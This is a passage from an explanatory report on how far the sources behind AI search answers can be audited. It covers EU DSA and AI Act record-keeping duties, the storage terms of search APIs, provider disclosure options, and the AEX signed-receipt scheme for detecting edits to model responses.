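The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests that week. It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. Outsiders can count the links in an AI Overview, but only Google knows how many people follow them.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's top tier of search engines, which until then had included only Google Search and Bing. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. A vetted researcher could then ask for the records a replay experiment needs, if OpenAI has kept them and the research concerns a systemic risk. That would include a study of how ChatGPT selects sources about an election, but probably not one of whether it gets museum opening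 hours right.

It is much less clear that Article 40 covers the search tools sold to developers. The Commission designated ChatGPT, and its notice doesn't mention OpenAI's developer interface. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) doesn't discuss it either. Article 40(12) is a poor fit because the responses go to paying developers and don't appear on a public interface.

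Article 40(4) may offer an indirect route. A designated company must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that this could include ChatGPT's chat function even when it doesn't search the web. A researcher might extend the argument to search software that ChatGPT shares with the developer tool. A researcher could also ask Google or Microsoft about the index and rankings behind their grounding tools, because those come from designated search engines. Researchers might learn from such requests how the shared search works, but not what a developer's agent received for a particular question.

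Anthropic's search tool lacks even this indirect route. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier, so Claude had no comparable duties when the Commission made its decision.

The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law, requires Google to share ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines, as Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* explains. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision lets chatbots with search functions qualify for this data if they meet the law's definition of a search engine. The law doesn't give researchers the same right, so an AI company could obtain Google ranking data that the people auditing its answers could not.

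## What could restore an audit trail?

Developers can restore most of the evidence chain now by running searches themselves and passing the results to a model, if their search contract lets them keep the text. When the model uses a provider's own search tool, only the provider can show what the tool returned, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Signed receipts can reveal whether anyone altered a record later, but they can't replace a missing record.

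| Remedy | Records it restores | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run retrieval | All six, for the developer's own product | The developer | Search fees, extra code and possibly a weaker index |
| Fuller disclosure | Up to all six, for the provider's product | The provider | Risks to copyright, privacy and the provider's index |
| Signed receipts | None, but they protect existing records | The provider and any intermediaries | A shared standard and the management of signing keys |
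| Required logs | Depends on the rule | Lawmakers or large customers | Storage, paperwork and a long wait |

### Developer-run retrieval

Anthropic's *Search results* describes a format for giving Claude search results from the developer's own system. Each result goes into a `search_result` block, which holds a source, a title and one or more blocks of text. One example uses a company's help pages:

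1. The developer describes a search tool to Claude and sends the user's question, "How do I configure the timeout settings?"
2. Claude asks to use the tool and supplies a search query.
3. The developer's program runs the search and returns two help pages as `search_result` blocks.
4. Claude writes the answer and attaches citations to the parts that draw on those pages.

The developer's program can log all six records of the evidence chain in this exchange, including the text from before and after any filter.

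The developer can also search first and put the results directly into the user's message. Anthropic suggests this for testing how Claude cites known content. It would suit the removal tests described earlier too, because the developer can delete one result and resend the rest.

Claude cites whole blocks of text, so the developer decides how precise the citations are by dividing the text into blocks. A citation to a long report can point to a specific paragraph if each paragraph is its own block, but only to the whole report if the report is a single block.

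The source can be any stable string, such as an internal document number, so a developer could use the identifier of a stored snapshot instead of a web address. The citation would then lead to the text Claude received, even if the page later changed.

Citations are off by default, and the developer must turn them on for all results in a request or for none. Claude may return few or no citations if the prompt asks for only JSON, a structured data format. The blocks hold only text, so a chart on a page is lost unless the developer describes it in text. Anthropic's Managed Agents also accept the blocks from a developer's own tool, which could help customers whose built-in web search comes without citations.

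Even a complete log can't show which text Claude relied on.

### Which search results can a developer keep?

A developer who runs the search still needs the right to store the results. Brave's *Search API Terms of Use*, updated in February 2026, allow only the "transient storage" that an application needs to operate. Customers can't keep any results after the contract ends.

Brave also forbids customers to use its results to "evaluate" or "benchmark" AI models or services. The list of banned uses ends with "or otherwise improve", so, as with Microsoft's terms, it is unclear whether an ordinary grounding check counts. Walters and colleagues tested models on frozen lists of Brave results. Anyone who wants to repeat that experiment should ask Brave for permission first.

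AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sells access to Brave's search, including a plan called Data for AI that does grant storage rights. The boundary between the plans isn't obvious. In *Does retaining llm context WebSearch results in AI chat require specific storage*, a post on Brave's community forum, a developer asked whether an internal assistant could keep results in a chat's history under a standard plan. The only reply gave the address of Brave's support team.

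The storage limit matters more now that Brave returns more text. According to AlternativeTo's *Brave updates its Search API with a new LLM context endpoint*, Brave can extract passages, tables, code and video captions from the top pages for a developer's own model. A developer on a standard plan can log this material while the application needs it, but can't build an archive from it. Microsoft likewise requires Web IQ customers to delete retrieved passages once a task is complete.

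Mojeek, a British search engine with its own index, openly sells storage rights. Its plan at £2 per 1,000 requests lets customers cache results for one hour, and its plan at £3 per 1,000 lets them store results indefinitely. A developer who makes a million searches a month would pay an extra £1,000 a month to keep the results. The results contain only addresses, titles and snippets, and customers must still respect publishers' copyright.

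Some indexes are open to researchers on more generous terms. Mwmbl, a community-built search engine, offers its results under a Creative Commons licence that permits non-commercial sharing, but it doesn't guarantee that the service will stay available. A consortium of 14 research institutions, including the European physics laboratory CERN, released a pilot of the Open Web Index in June 2025. Academic, commercial and independent teams can use it under a general research licence, and the consortium handles commercial terms case by case.

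The Open Web Index may not be a dependable replacement for a commercial search engine. The University of Passau describes it as in a test phase, with EU funding until February 2026. OpenWebSearch.EU was still promoting the project at an industry forum that autumn, but this doesn't show how current the index is. Public funding also doesn't remove the legal limits on sharing web text. *Legal Open euRopean wEb iNdex (LOREN)* (2026) examines how copyright and data protection law constrain such an index.

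| Index | What the developer receives | What the developer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Brave, standard plans | Ranked results or extracted passages | Only what the application needs while it operates |
| Brave, Data for AI plan | Search results | Results, under the plan's storage rights |
| Mojeek, £2 plan | Addresses, titles and snippets | Results for one hour |
| Mojeek, £3 plan | Addresses, titles and snippets | Results indefinitely |
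| Mwmbl | Search results | Results for non-commercial use |
| Open Web Index | Index data | Data for uses the research licence allows |

A developer can depend less on these terms by using the search engine only to find addresses, then downloading the pages and giving the model those copies. The saved copies are then an exact record of what the model read, although the search company's contract still covers the list of results and copyright still covers the pages.

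### What providers could disclose

The most useful thing a provider could add to its responses is the exact text that the model received after filtering. In the museum example, this would show whether the sentence about winter hours reached the model. Some smaller additions would also help:

- A list of consulted sources, which OpenAI already supplies on request.
- The original address of each page instead of a redirect.
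- The time when the system copied each page. Anthropic's web fetch tool can already return a retrieval time.
- The versions of the model, the search tool and the index.

An auditor could tell from the index versions that two answers drew on different data. But no one could repeat the earlier search unless the provider had also kept the old index, which would be expensive.

Copyright is a serious objection to returning full pages, especially from publishers that licensed their text for a limited purpose, but a weaker one to returning short passages, since Bing's old API gave developers snippets for years. Anthropic's fetch tool even returns whole pages.

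The record raises privacy concerns because a model may put details from a user's question into its search queries, and web pages contain personal data. Returning the record to the developer exposes little more about the user, since the developer usually has the question already, but sending it to an outside auditor exposes more.

The risk that a rival will copy the index is harder to dismiss. Limits on volume would slow copying, but they would also restrict large audits.

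A provider could meet some of these objections by returning a hash of the text and keeping the text itself. In a dispute, it could show the text to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash to check that the provider hadn't changed the text since the answer. The hash is much less useful to a developer who doesn't have the text, because downloading the page again can produce a different hash even if the relevant passage is the same.

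A hash can also reveal the text behind it if that text is easy to guess. Someone could hash each of the likely ways to write that a museum is closed on Mondays until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it. Only the auditor should be shown the string.

The provider would have to keep the text long enough to investigate later complaints. Google, for example, stores Gemini API prompts and answers for 30 days, which would be too short for a complaint in June about an answer from March. Storage need not cost much. If a model reads ten passages of 2,000 characters for each answer, a service with a million answers a day would collect about 20 gigabytes of text daily. Six months of text would take up about 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Securing the data and handling requests for it would cost more.

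Vetted auditors could inspect the stored text on the provider's systems without taking copies. This would protect publishers and the index better than sending text to every developer. The EU already vets researchers for access to platform data. Such audits would work well for checking a sample of answers, but would probably be too slow for a developer who has to explain one wrong answer to a customer this week.

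### How signed receipts work

An auditor who receives a log from a developer can't easily tell whether the developer edited it. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a receipt that would expose such edits. AEX, short for Attestation EXtension, adds a digital signature to the responses of existing model APIs. Guan designed it partly in response to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Guan cites an audit by Yage Zhang and colleagues that found 17 of these services in 187 research papers.

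For an ordinary response, AEX works as follows:

1. The developer's program asks for a receipt in its request. It can include a nonce, a random string for one-time use, and it can insist on an error message if the service can't supply a receipt.
2. The signer, usually the provider or a gateway, converts the request into a standard form so that spacing and the order of fields don't matter. It then calculates a hash, called the request commitment.
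3. It calculates a second hash from the complete response, called the output commitment.
4. It signs the two hashes together with a private key that only it holds.
5. The developer's program recalculates both hashes from its own copies and checks the signature with the signer's public key.

If anyone changes a word of the answer after the signer hashes it, the check fails. The developer can make the request commitment cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, the hash also records which of the chosen fields were absent. If the developer lists the tools field but leaves it out of the request, a gateway that adds a tool will cause a mismatch.

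Streaming needs another method because the answer arrives in pieces. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is:

*C*₀ = hash(request commitment, effective request commitment)

*C*ᵢ = hash(*C*ᵢ₋₁, hash(*i*, piece *i*))

The effective request is the version the service runs after any declared changes. If there are no changes, the first line contains the original request commitment twice. Each later value depends on the one before it, and the value after the last piece is the output commitment.

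Suppose the answer arrives in two pieces, "The museum opens on Mondays" and then ", except in January." Removing, editing or swapping a piece changes the final value. If the connection breaks after the first piece, the final receipt never arrives, and the program marks the answer as truncated. The signer can also sign checkpoints during the stream. A checkpoint after the first piece would prove that the piece was genuine, although it is misleading without the rest.

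Gateways often change requests for good reasons, such as adding a company's safety instructions. With AEX, a trusted gateway signs a receipt containing the request's hashes from before and after the change. The developer's program can then follow the hashes from the original request to the one the service ran.

AEX treats changes to answers in a similar way. If a gateway removes a phone number, the provider signs the original answer, and the gateway signs a receipt that links the original hash to the new one. Without needing to see the original answer, the developer's program checks that the hashes connect and that it trusts each signer, but it can't tell whether the gateway removed only the phone number. AEX doesn't allow checkpoints for altered answers, because a checkpoint describes the provider's original stream.

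Guan built a prototype with a gateway, two intermediaries and a simulated provider on one computer. It passed all 60 automated tests, including some in which Guan altered or cut off responses. In 100 timed runs across five scenarios, every receipt passed the check, and the median checking time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The prototype shows that the design can work and the calculations are fast, but not how receipts would perform with a real model, over the internet or between software from different companies.

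### A valid receipt for a wrong answer

If OpenAI had used AEX to sign the wrong answer about PayPal's chief executive, the receipt would still have been valid, because it would have proved only that OpenAI returned that answer to that request.

The receipt wouldn't have shown whether the wrong name came from the outdated article, the question or the model's training. Guan says that AEX can't rule out hidden prompts or hidden retrieval, and can't identify the exact model that ran. AEX also depends on an honest signer, because a dishonest one can sign a false record.

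Receipts are more useful when the developer runs the search, because the retrieved text is then part of the request and the request commitment can cover it. An auditor could confirm that the developer sent that text and received that answer. With agent-mediated access, the provider adds the retrieved text after the request arrives, and the developer has no copy to check.

A provider could extend the scheme by treating the retrieved text as a declared change to the request and including its hash in the receipt. Guan doesn't propose this, and the provider would still have to keep the text and show it to the auditor. Even then, the receipt would prove only that the model received the text. Showing that the text influenced the answer would take an experiment like ProvenAI's removal test.

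The signer has to keep old public keys available, because an auditor who checks a March receipt in June needs the key from March. Developers should also use a nonce for any request that someone could guess, because the hash might otherwise reveal the request.

### Does the EU AI Act require logs of retrieved text?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include tools that screen job applicants, but usually not assistants that use the web to answer general questions.

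According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation. The Article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those systems must log the times of use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

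The Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, which the system uses to produce an output. A web page that an agent retrieves fits this definition well. But Article 12 explicitly requires input data only in logs for biometric systems, so companies with other systems could argue that logging times, queries and error codes is enough. This argument is weak for a recruitment tool that looks up applicants online, because nobody could investigate a false claim about an applicant without the text it came from. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, but this guidance is not legally binding.

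The European Union postponed these rules in its Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the Act:

| High-risk system | Logging rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for the listed uses were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether a new search tool counts as a significant change will probably depend on what the system does with the results.

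*EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) puts the minimum storage period for logs at six months, which would cover a complaint in June about an answer from March. However, the Act only requires a company to keep logs under its control. A recruitment firm that uses Bing grounding couldn't store text that Microsoft never shows it.

The firm might be able to demand more from its supplier. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendments add fines for breaching this duty. The firm could use Article 25 to ask for retrieved text if Article 12 covers it. Otherwise, the supplier could reply that the firm doesn't need the text to comply.

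Regulators can also ask for records. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and retain the data needed to check compliance. It can appoint independent auditors to help. With some exceptions, these powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large search engines. They may therefore cover search tools for developers that researchers have no clear right to study under the Digital Services Act. But the AI Office can use the information only to enforce the AI Act, which sets no general standard for accurate citations. An order to retain data also can't recover text that a company has already deleted.

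Large customers can act before these dates. A hospital could require its software supplier to keep all six records for a year and show them to an auditor. But the supplier's search contract might forbid this. Google, for example, lets customers keep grounded answers for as long as a law or regulation requires, but this exception doesn't cover a promise to a hospital. The supplier would have to negotiate with Google or run its own searches on an index whose provider sells storage rights.
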